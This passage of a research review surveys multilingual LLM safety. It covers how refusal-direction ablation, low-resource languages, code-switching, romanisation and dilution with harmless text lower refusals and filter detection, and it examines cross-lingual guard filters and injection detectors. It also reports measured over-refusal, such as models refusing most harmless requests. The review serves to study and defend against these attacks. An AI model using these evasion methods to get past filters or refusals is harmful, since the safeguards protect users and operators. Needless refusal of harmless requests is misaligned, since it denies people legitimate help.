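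*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 languages with 572 harmful prompts in each. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the prompts in English and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. It complied with 29 percent in Korean and 25 percent in Japanese, even though Japanese is a high-resource language.

When Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction, compliance rose sharply in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, raising compliance to around 90 percent or more. They conclude that a model uses much the same refusal mechanism in every language. They attribute the failures in other languages to a weaker signal reaching that mechanism, because harmful and harmless prompts produce activations that lie closer together than in English.

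Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026). The last column of the table gives the silhouette score, which measures how well the harmful and harmless prompts separate inside the model. It is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

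| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25 to 99 percent. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance was already so high that it could rise only slightly. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

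Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the compliance rate. By this measure the English direction also had a substantial effect in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well, except in Bashkir, where Δ was only 0.13.

Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had much less effect. With the Bashkir direction removed, the model still complied with only 6 percent of English prompts. On Bashkir prompts, compliance fell from 88 to 72 percent, though it should have risen if the direction carried a signal to refuse. This may be a limit of the method, which needs refusals to measure, because the model refuses few Bashkir prompts.

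Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree and that directions from strongly misaligned languages (those in which the model rarely refuses) do not work reliably in any language. The second claim is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent, about 0.63 of the possible increase (Δ). Δ is also unstable when compliance is already close to 100 percent. In Tajik, compliance could rise by only eight points, so a one-point change moves Δ by 0.125.

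Ivanova also tested whether adding the English direction to the model's activations would produce refusals. Compliance fell to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik when this direction is added, though less reliably than in Belarusian.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model fails to recognise harm in these languages or recognises it and fails to act. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of three open models in 23 languages, argues for the second view. The low separation scores support the first but do not rule out the second, because two groups of activations can lie close together on average and still differ consistently along one direction, which a later layer could use. A failure to act might need only an adjustment to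 when the model refuses, while a failure to recognise harm would need better training in the language. The evidence for both views comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

### Models that cannot write the language

Mismatched generalisation implies that a very weak model should be hard to attack in a language it hardly knows. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters and translated their 70 harmful questions into Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. Many of the models officially support only English, and attacks on these generally succeeded less often in Bengali and Swahili than in Chinese or Italian, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4.

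The paper's main text attributes the low attack success rates to the models' inability to write coherently in these languages, but its appendix calls this explanation only likely. The paper measures whether answers were relevant for complex English jailbreaks, but not for the translated questions. Models that support many languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2, had relatively high rates in Arabic and Korean. They may know those languages well enough to answer but have had too little safety training in them.

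A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model refuses well or that it writes nonsense. To tell which, testers also need to measure how well the model answers harmless questions in the same language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) includes both measurements. In low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.67 out of 5 for correct answers and the 70B version scored 4.01, but their attack success rates were almost the same, at 18.5 and 17.9 percent.

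To carry out an injected Bashkir instruction hidden in the project plan, an assistant has to understand it and write a correct tool call. An assistant that fails to follow the instruction because it knows too little Bashkir may become vulnerable when the developer releases a version with better language skills, even if its safety training has not changed.

### Errors by translators and judges

Studies differ in how they count answers that make no sense. Yong and colleagues treat them as failed attacks, Shen and colleagues leave them out, and Zhao and colleagues, who count only a meaningful refusal as a failure, treat them as successes. These three rules give attack success rates of 29, 86 and 95 percent, respectively, when applied to GPT-4's answers in Hmong. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

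Translation errors usually make an attack look weaker than it is. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes took a request for a computer script to mean a script for a play. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested harmful multi-message conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With machine translation, attacks succeeded 73 percent of the time in English but only 46 percent in Xhosa and 49 percent in Zulu. Those two languages had the worst translations, and more of the answers in them were irrelevant.

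When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the attack success rate rose by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. Human attackers also raised the English rate by 15 points, with no translation to correct, so much of the improvement probably came from people adapting to what the model wrote. Marx and Dunaiski instead conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

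The judge, usually another language model that labels the answers, can also introduce errors. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels agreed closely with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but those answers had been translated into English. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that two automatic judges gave different refusal rates for the same models in ten African languages. The judge that found more refusals accepted longer inputs, so it may have processed parts of the answers that the other cut off. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures refusals in Somali, a native speaker checked a sample of the judge's labels.

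Even accurately translated test prompts cover only the harms that the English writers thought of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that most tests use translated English prompts, which miss harms specific to a place or culture. They cite a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people. Yet in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment*, the same model had the lowest attack success rate in low-resource languages of the seven models tested, at 1.2 percent.

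### Current models

Simply translating a harmful request works less often than in 2023, at least on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 well-translated prompts to seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, doing so for 17 percent of prompts in Zulu and 13 percent in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant. With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

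Marx and Dunaiski compare these results with a rate of 83 percent that they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT in Swahili. Deng and colleagues' averages imply that the rate for plain translation was at most about 17 percent, so the 83 percent figure cannot be for plain translation. It is close to what Deng and colleagues found with the English jailbreak added. Models have probably improved since 2023, but by much less than this comparison suggests.

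*LSR* (2026) found a much larger gap in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The test used only 14 prompts per language, so the true rate for Igala could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent, and the order of the four Nigerian languages is uncertain. The difference from English is still too large to be explained by chance. *AfriGuard* (October 2026) also found that models refused unsafe prompts less often in most of the African languages it tested than in English translation.

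In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment*, the average success rate of attacks in low-resource languages varied widely among open models, from 1.2 percent for GPT-OSS to 37 percent for Mistral-Nemo. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human annotators for the final judgment of each answer, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

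Developers' own results cover mainly widely spoken languages. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, with little difference between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of the seven is a low-resource language, so the result has little bearing on Yoruba or Tajik. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes high rates of harmless answers and few refusals of harmless requests. An overall rate can hide one weak language, since a model that gave harmless answers 99 percent of the time in six languages and 85 percent in a seventh would still average 97 percent.

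Current models from OpenAI and Google rarely refuse legitimate questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o wrongly refused about 16 of 3,600. Of these refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu, which are low-resource languages, and none were in English.

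## Code-switching and transliterated text

Most tests of filters and refusals use one language at a time, but many people code-switch, which means they mix two or more languages within one text or sentence. Transliteration means writing a language in a different script. When the new script is the Latin alphabet, as when people type Bangla in Latin letters, it is also called romanisation. A filter that handles English and Bangla well may still miss an attack that mixes them if its developers trained and tested it only on texts entirely in one language or the other.

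Blocking all such text would also block ordinary writing. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao et al., 2026) describes code-switching as the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging services. Bangla has roughly 250 million speakers, who, according to *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026), routinely write it in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Blocking the last two forms would reject a great many harmless messages. Existing filters already carry a similar risk for dialects, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026).

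### Labels, keywords and scripts

A service that chooses its filter or threshold by language will usually label a mixed text with the language that has the most words. Suppose the shared project plan has 600 English words and one injected 20-word sentence in Swahili. The service would probably label the whole plan as English and apply its English settings to the Swahili sentence. Labelling each sentence separately would fix this case, but not a sentence that changes language halfway. Nobody seems to have measured how often wrong labels let attacks through, since tests of filters on mixed text pass the text directly to the filter.

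Gupta and colleagues attribute the success of mixed-language jailbreaks to "lexical dilution", which weakens defences that depend on keywords. They do not measure the effect, but a very simple filter shows how it could work. Suppose the filter gives each word i a weight w_i and scores a text of n words by the average:

s = (1/n) · Σ w_i

In an invented example, a filter scores text by the average weight of its words. A ten-word sentence contains two suspicious English words with a weight of 5 each, and the other words have a weight of 0, so the score is 1. If one of the suspicious words is written in a language the filter does not cover, the score falls to 0.5. If both stay in English but 30 harmless words are added around the sentence, the score falls to 0.25. The first drop comes from a gap in the filter's vocabulary, and only the second is dilution. A plain list of banned words has the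 same gap but is not affected by dilution, because adding words does not remove a banned one. Modern filters process words in context, so both effects may be weaker in practice.

Filters can also miss romanised words. A filter trained on Bangla script has learned from tokens made of Bangla letters, and the same word in Latin letters produces different tokens. People also spell romanised words in many ways. But Latin letters can help a model trained mostly on English, whose tokeniser may split other scripts into meaningless fragments. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which adding romanised text to prompts improved models' performance on languages written in non-Latin scripts.

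### The same prompts in three written forms

Kabir and colleagues tested these effects on 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe. They prepared each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in a mixed form with about 40 percent of its words in English, Hindi or Urdu. They then had three filters and six general models classify the prompts as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the unsafe prompts were classified as safe.

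| Unsafe prompts missed | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Six general models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |

Mixing the languages made little difference, but romanisation roughly doubled the misses of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, two filters built for many languages. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts when they were romanised. It may have recognised more of them or may simply flag more romanised text of every kind, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which.

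In the paper's opening example, all six general models flagged a request written in Bangla script, but five of them passed it in mixed form. The average difference is smaller, so this example is not typical.

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own filter on all three forms, and it missed at most 1 percent of unsafe prompts in each. But the test was probably too easy. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 were product reviews that the team had used templates to turn into customer-service requests, which look quite unlike harmful requests.

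### Ten languages in one prompt

In an earlier study, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) mixed many more languages. They started with the 315 harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues had translated into nine languages, and had a language model combine the versions of each prompt into one text. The combined texts contained almost eight languages on average, and about a fifth of the tokens were English. Yoo, Yang and Lee tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and published the following attack success rates for six of them.

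| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |
| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% |

The average success rate was more than twice as high for the mixed prompts as for the English ones. The paper's headline claim that mixing achieved 46.7 percent more attacks than English does not match these figures and may be a slip, since 46.7 percent is also the success rate against Qwen 1.5. Using Javanese alone, a low-resource language, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase, so mixing languages added only about four points more. Attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded more often in Javanese than in the mixture. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's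 low rates may reflect training on the same prompts, many of which came from a collection published by Anthropic.

The English rates are far higher than the 1 percent or less that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same prompts. One reason is that Yoo and colleagues counted any answer with unsafe content as a success, even if it also contained a refusal. GPT-4o used refusal wording in 99.2 percent of its answers to English prompts, so at most 0.8 percent were unsafe without a refusal. It used such wording in only 54 percent of its answers to mixed prompts. If only unsafe answers without a refusal counted as successes, the relative difference between English and mixed prompts could be much larger.

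The team then varied the number of languages from two to ten, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and attacks succeeded more often as the number rose. Among mixtures of six languages, attacks also succeeded more often when more of the languages were low-resource. These effects are hard to separate because three of the ten languages were low-resource, so 53 percent of the possible pairs include at least one, while every mixture of eight does. The experiment also provides little evidence about English mixed with one other language, because only a fifth of the pairs include English.

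### English mixed with one other language

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) chose mixtures of English and one other language because people are more likely to write them. They tested their own filter, MrGuard, and five others on mixed-language versions of Deng and colleagues' prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average score for prompts written in a single language, including English.

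| Filter | English | English mixed with another language | Single languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 36.0 |

Every prompt was harmful, so a filter could not raise a false alarm and its precision was always perfect. In that case

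F1 = 2R / (1 + R),

where R is recall. By this formula, Aegis 2.0 caught about 77 percent of the English prompts and 30 percent of the mixed ones. The scores say nothing about false positives, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100.

All six filters did worse on mixed prompts than on English ones, but none did worse than its average for single languages, apparently because filters can recognise the English words in a mixture. On XSafety, a second collection, four of the six again scored between their English result and their single-language average. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and MrGuard, scored slightly lower on mixtures than on either, MrGuard by two points or less. These results give little evidence that mixing a language with English makes a prompt harder for a filter than using that language alone.

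MrGuard and Aegis 2.0 use the same base model and 30,000 English training examples. Yang and colleagues added 6,000 examples in other languages and trained MrGuard to write a short explanation before its verdict. The explanations may matter as much as the languages, since GuardReasoner also reasons before deciding and came second after training only on English. But GuardReasoner's English training set was about four times as large, which may also have helped.

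Surrounding text had a much larger effect than mixing. When Yang and colleagues placed each harmful prompt among harmless questions in Vietnamese, Llama Guard 3's score fell from 77.1 to 8.7, which corresponds to recall below 5 percent. DuoGuard's fell below 1, while MrGuard still scored 92.4. Dilution would produce this result, and the setup resembles the project plan, where pages of ordinary text surround one hostile sentence. But they didn't test the prompts with harmless English around them, so the cause could be the extra text rather than the change of language.

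### Mixed-language speech

As in low-resource languages, a model may give fewer harmful answers to mixed text because it does not understand the request. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tried to distinguish this from refusal in nine models that accept spoken input. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 similar but harmless ones, in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and in all ten pairs of these languages. Native speakers checked the wording and the synthesised speech.

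A language model sorted the answers to harmful prompts into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which are off-topic answers that usually mean the model misunderstood. The last category comes from Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, a set of jailbreak tests in African languages. These are the averages for the nine models:

| Response to harmful speech | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
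|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Deflection | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language changed little. With two other languages, deflections and harmful answers both increased. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered properly fell from 70.9 to 55.7 percent, which confirmed that they understood less. If misunderstanding were the only effect, harmful answers should have fallen as well. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude from the increase that the models' safety training also works less well on mixed speech.

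Part of the increase may arise because the one-language average includes English, which usually had the fewest harmful answers, while the last column excludes it. If no English prompt had succeeded, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5 percent, almost the same as the mixtures. Refusal rates are better evidence that mixing languages itself has an effect. Even if the models had refused every English prompt, their refusal rate in the other four languages would have averaged 76.9 percent, well above the 69.8 percent for mixtures.

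Separating harmful answers from deflections is also difficult for people. Two human annotators disagreed on 24 of 180 answers, and 21 of those disagreements were over this distinction.

Individual models differed greatly. Voxtral gave harmful answers to about half of the prompts in every condition. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain this, because Voxtral solved 73 percent of a set of spoken maths problems. SALMoNN's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8 percent in one language to 10.7 percent with two languages other than English. It solved only 2 percent of the maths problems and refused 62 percent of harmless requests in a single language, so its lower rate is not a sign of good safety training.

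Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried a defence that instructed the models to restate unclear requests in English and check the speaker's intention before answering. With this instruction, GPT-4o refused 88 percent of harmful prompts and 89 percent of harmless ones. Without it, it refused only about 11 percent of the harmless prompts and nearly as many harmful ones.

### Natural and artificial mixtures

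Gupta and colleagues describe two rules from linguistics for how bilingual people switch languages: speakers switch where the grammar of both languages fits, and they do not switch between the root of a word and its ending. Kabir and colleagues made their mixed Bangla prompts by automatic word substitution, which they acknowledge does not follow such rules. A model generated their romanised prompts, which are probably spelled more consistently than messages people type. Yoo and colleagues' prompts mix eight languages at once, which hardly anyone does when writing.

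Akinode and colleagues produced prompts closer to natural writing. Fluent bilingual speakers wrote examples that mixed English with Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili or Yoruba. A model used these examples to generate 343 prompts for each language, and annotators corrected them for naturalness. The collection does not include word-substituted versions of the same prompts, so it cannot show whether artificial mixtures give different results.

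Artificial mixtures could overstate the problem, because models' training data contains natural code-switching but little that resembles random substitution. They could also understate it. When Yoo and colleagues built their mixtures from machine translations instead of human ones, the average success rate fell from 30 to 26 percent, even though the models understood the prompts better. The researchers suggest that the human translators had used slang and indirect wording that models were less likely to recognise as harmful.

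There is even less evidence on romanised text. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that earlier safety tests generally treat Bangla as one language, without separating romanised, mixed or irregularly spelled text. The results also conflict. Kabir and colleagues cite IndicJR, a test of South Asian languages, which found fewer successful jailbreaks with romanised or mixed prompts when models had to answer in a fixed format.

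For an operator, the largest gap in this evidence is the false-positive rate on real mixed-language messages. MrGuard's mixed-language prompts were all harmful, and most of the safe Bangla prompts were templates. None of these experiments hid a mixed-language instruction in a document.

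## Detectors built to work across languages

Researchers have tried four ways to make a filter recognise an attack in any language. They translate the text into English and classify the translation, compare the text with known English attacks, classify the text from a multilingual model's internal activity, or train the filter on examples in many languages. Most of these detectors look for jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, but MIPIAD, a detector for English and Bangla, looks for instructions hidden in documents.

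### Translating before classifying

An operator who already has a good English filter can translate everything else into English first. Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a filter that does this and then examines the English text in three ways at once. A classifier trained on attacks gives a probability P_C that the text is harmful. A search through a library of known harmful and harmless prompts gives a similarity score R. A general language model with no training on attacks gives a second probability, P_Z. The filter adds them with fixed weights,

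S = w₁·P_C + w₂·R + w₃·P_Z,

and blocks the text if S reaches a threshold. If S is close to the threshold or the three results disagree, a human reviewer decides. Once the reviewer confirms an attack, the system can add it to the library in under two minutes, while retraining the classifier takes two to four hours. The whole check takes 47 milliseconds on average.

Hasan and colleagues report detection rates above 96 percent in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, although their own table includes a rate of 94.3 percent for Arabic. The rates also vary with the model the filter protects, from 96.5 to 99.5 percent in English alone. This is odd because a filter that reads only the prompt should give the same result whichever model receives it. Comparisons within one model are therefore safer. With GPT-4o, detection was 99.1 percent in English and 97.5 percent in Arabic, and the false-positive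 rate nearly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.5 percent. Mistral 7B showed a similar difference.

Machine translation works well for all five of these languages, so the results are little evidence of performance in Yoruba or Tajik. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose the hostile meaning in low-resource languages and in text that heavily mixes languages.

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tried the same approach in 132 languages. Their filter identifies the language, translates any non-English text into English and passes the result to a classifier, which writes a short assessment before its verdict. They suspected that ordinary translation models handle harmful text badly because their training data contains little of it, so they fine-tuned their translator on such text. The classifier correctly judged 97.2 percent of the English test texts, but only 70.4 percent of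 the same texts in 132 languages.

The classifier was the same in both cases, so the 27-point difference must come from translation or language identification. Accuracy was also lower in well-resourced languages, at 70.4 percent in French and 70.8 percent in Spanish, compared with 85 percent in Hindi. Llama Guard 3 8B, which processes French without translating it, scored 87.2 percent on the same French texts, about five points below its English result. The French texts had therefore evidently kept their meaning, and most of X-Guard's loss in French probably came from its own translator.

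Bell and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers for detecting toxic text, especially in low-resource languages. Toxic text, meaning insults and abuse, may survive translation better than a disguised instruction. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends largely on the quality of the translator.

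Using a large language model as the translator brings other problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter, reports using such models to translate harmful prompts for training. The models sometimes refused, translated their own instructions instead of the prompt, or repeated the same words. Repetition affected more than 27 percent of one provider's Yoruba output. These translations were from English, which is usually harder than translating into it. But if a translator inside a filter fails in one of these ways, the classifier receives the faulty output instead of a translation and may pass the original text as harmless.

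Sentra-Guard also cuts every text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. That is enough for many chat messages, but in the shared project plan the filter would process only the first few lines and miss the injected sentence.

### Comparing text with known English attacks

A multilingual encoder turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, ideally whatever their language. Alanova and colleagues use this to avoid both translation and training. They collected 13,811 English attack prompts, which they call a codebook, and computed a vector for each. A new text x gets the score

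s(x) = max f(x) · c, taken over all c in C,

where f(x) is the vector of x, C is the set of codebook vectors, and every vector has length 1. The product f(x) · c is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The filter blocks x if its closest match in the codebook is similar enough.

This takes little compute, and an operator can cover a new attack by adding one vector. But because s(x) is a maximum, adding vectors can raise scores but never lower them, and this applies to harmless texts too. On one test set, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised the share of English attacks caught from 94.8 to 98.1 percent and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 63.2 to 80.1 percent.

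The team tested the filter on English prompts and their Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations, using four test sets. The table shows how many attacks the filter caught at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent.

| Test set | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Injection prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 20–23% |
| Injection prompts from another source | 91.9% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14–21% |
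| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 5–6% |

The kind of attack affected the results far more than the language did. Translation lowered the result by at most 13 points, but the English result fell by almost 90 points between the second test set and the last. In all four languages, the filter detects attacks that closely resemble its codebook, but it misses nearly all others, even in English.

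The weak result on the first test set is surprising, since the codebook came from the same collection. The harmless prompts in that collection may look so much like attacks that only a very high threshold keeps false positives down.

On this test set, keeping false positives near 1 percent required a threshold of 0.79 in English but only 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations. With these separate thresholds, the filter caught 27 percent of English attacks and 23 to 25 percent of translated ones. Here translation mostly lowered all the scores by a similar amount, so a separate threshold for each language largely makes up for the drop.

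Alanova and colleagues also placed the filter in front of three language models and report that it cut successful jailbreaks on the first test set by 96.2 percent on average. They say they achieved such reductions under strict limits on false positives, but their numbers contradict this. Their counts imply that the filter blocked at least 97 percent of the translated attacks, missing at most about 14 of 500. At a false-positive rate near 1 percent, it caught about a fifth of them. The larger reduction must come from a much lower threshold. In English, catching 98 percent of these attacks meant flagging 80 percent of harmless prompts.

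### Classifying from a model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents text as vectors, and in some layers a sentence and its translation have similar vectors. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) use such layers in OMNIGUARD, a detector they present in *MULTIGUARD*. They give the model English sentences and their translations, look for a layer where the vectors match well, and train a small classifier on that layer's vectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

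*OMNIGUARD* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, measures the match with a universality score:

U = (1/N) · Σ_i cos(e_i, l_i) − (1/(N(N−1))) · Σ_{i≠j} cos(e_i, l_j)

Here e_i is the vector of the i-th English sentence out of N, l_i is the vector of its translation, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translations of other sentences.

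The subtraction matters because some layers give similar vectors to almost all sentences. Suppose that in one layer the similarity is 0.95 for true translations and 0.93 for unrelated sentences, so U is 0.02. In another layer they are 0.70 and 0.20, so U is 0.50. The second layer is more useful, even though its translations match less closely, because its vectors reflect what each sentence means.

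Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD classified harmful prompts 11.57 percent more accurately than the strongest competing detector in a multilingual test. It was also about 120 times faster than the next fastest detector, because it reuses vectors the model already computes when it processes the prompt. The detector needs access to those vectors, so companies can add it to open models they run themselves but generally not to commercial models they use through an API. Each new model also needs a new search for layers and a new classifier.

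This approach probably works worst in languages such as Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, where Qwen2.5 14B's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were close together. Access to a model's internal activity also does not guarantee good detection. JBShield, another detector that uses it, flagged most of the harmless prompts in the test of eleven languages.

### Training on many languages

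The most direct remedy is to train the filter on labelled examples in every language it should cover. Kumar and colleagues did this in *PolyGuard* (2025), a family of filters for 17 languages. They also released a test set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in those languages. Much of it is machine translations that people checked, and the rest comes from real conversations.

PolyGuard's 17 training languages are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Thai and eleven European languages, including English. They do not include Bangla, and PolyGuard's many misses in the earlier test of Bangla prompts suggest that its training did not carry over well to that language.

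HaloGuard covers more languages. Its developers, mainly at the American company Astroware AI, trained filters with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages. For each type of harmful request, they also wrote harmless ones with the same topic and vocabulary, such as a question about arson from a fire investigator. This keeps the filter from learning to flag every text that mentions an accelerant.

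In an early version, the filter learned a different shortcut, which was to label text as harmful if it was in Chinese script. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so every training text in Chinese script was harmful and the script alone was enough to label them all correctly. The filter rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A test made up only of harmful prompts would not have revealed the problem, since the filter would have caught every Chinese attack.

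The developers corrected this by translating the harmless prompts as well. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports error rates for groups of languages. These almost certainly come from PolyGuard's test set, because the reported averages match, to within rounding, those obtained by weighting each group by its number of languages in that set. The set's only "Indic" language is Hindi, and its only "Southeast Asian" language is Thai. The breakdown therefore appears to be the same evaluation as the developers' PolyGuard test, although they present it as a second one that confirms the result.

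| Language | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

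When all languages are measured on the same test, the smaller filter flags harmless prompts at almost the same rate in English, 22.1 percent, as in Arabic and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developers say it flags four to five times as many in most other languages as in English, but their English rate of 4.3 percent comes from different test sets. Balanced training data therefore seems to have removed the shortcut for the Arabic and East Asian scripts, and to have worked better than the developers claim.

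In Hindi and Thai, though, the smaller filter caught more than 90 percent of harmful prompts but also flagged about two-thirds of harmless ones, too many for any operator to use it to block messages in those languages at that threshold. The developers blame the small share of harmful examples in their Indic and Southeast Asian training data, about 29 and 30 percent. But the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25 percent) and for languages in Arabic script (28 percent), where the filter did much better. Fewer harmful examples should also make a filter less likely to flag text, so the cause is still unclear.

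HaloGuard's training data also includes Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali, but PolyGuard's test set contains no African language, so the report has no error rates for them. The quality of this training data is harder to judge. For most languages, a language model checked that each translated request was still harmful. In an Amharic pilot, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

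Each translated training text is in a single language, and the developers expect the filter to give only partial protection against code-switching. MrGuard handled code-switching well in its own tests. Once trained, however, a small filter like this takes little compute to run, because it needs neither a translator nor access to the model it protects.

For long documents, the developers propose splitting the text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole document if any window looks unsafe. This finds a hostile sentence wherever it stands, but it also adds up the false alarms. If the filter flags a harmless window with probability p, and the n windows are independent, it flags a harmless document with probability

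1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent per window, the detector would flag about 16 percent of harmless four-window documents if the windows were independent. Windows from the same document are related, so the true figure would be somewhat different.

### Detecting hidden instructions in English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested a detector on indirect injection. They took attack texts from BIPIA, an English benchmark for indirect injection, translated them into Bangla, and inserted them at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, abstracts, computer code and question-answering passages. The training and test sets used different source documents and different categories of attack, so the detector could not succeed just by memorising the documents and attacks it saw in training.

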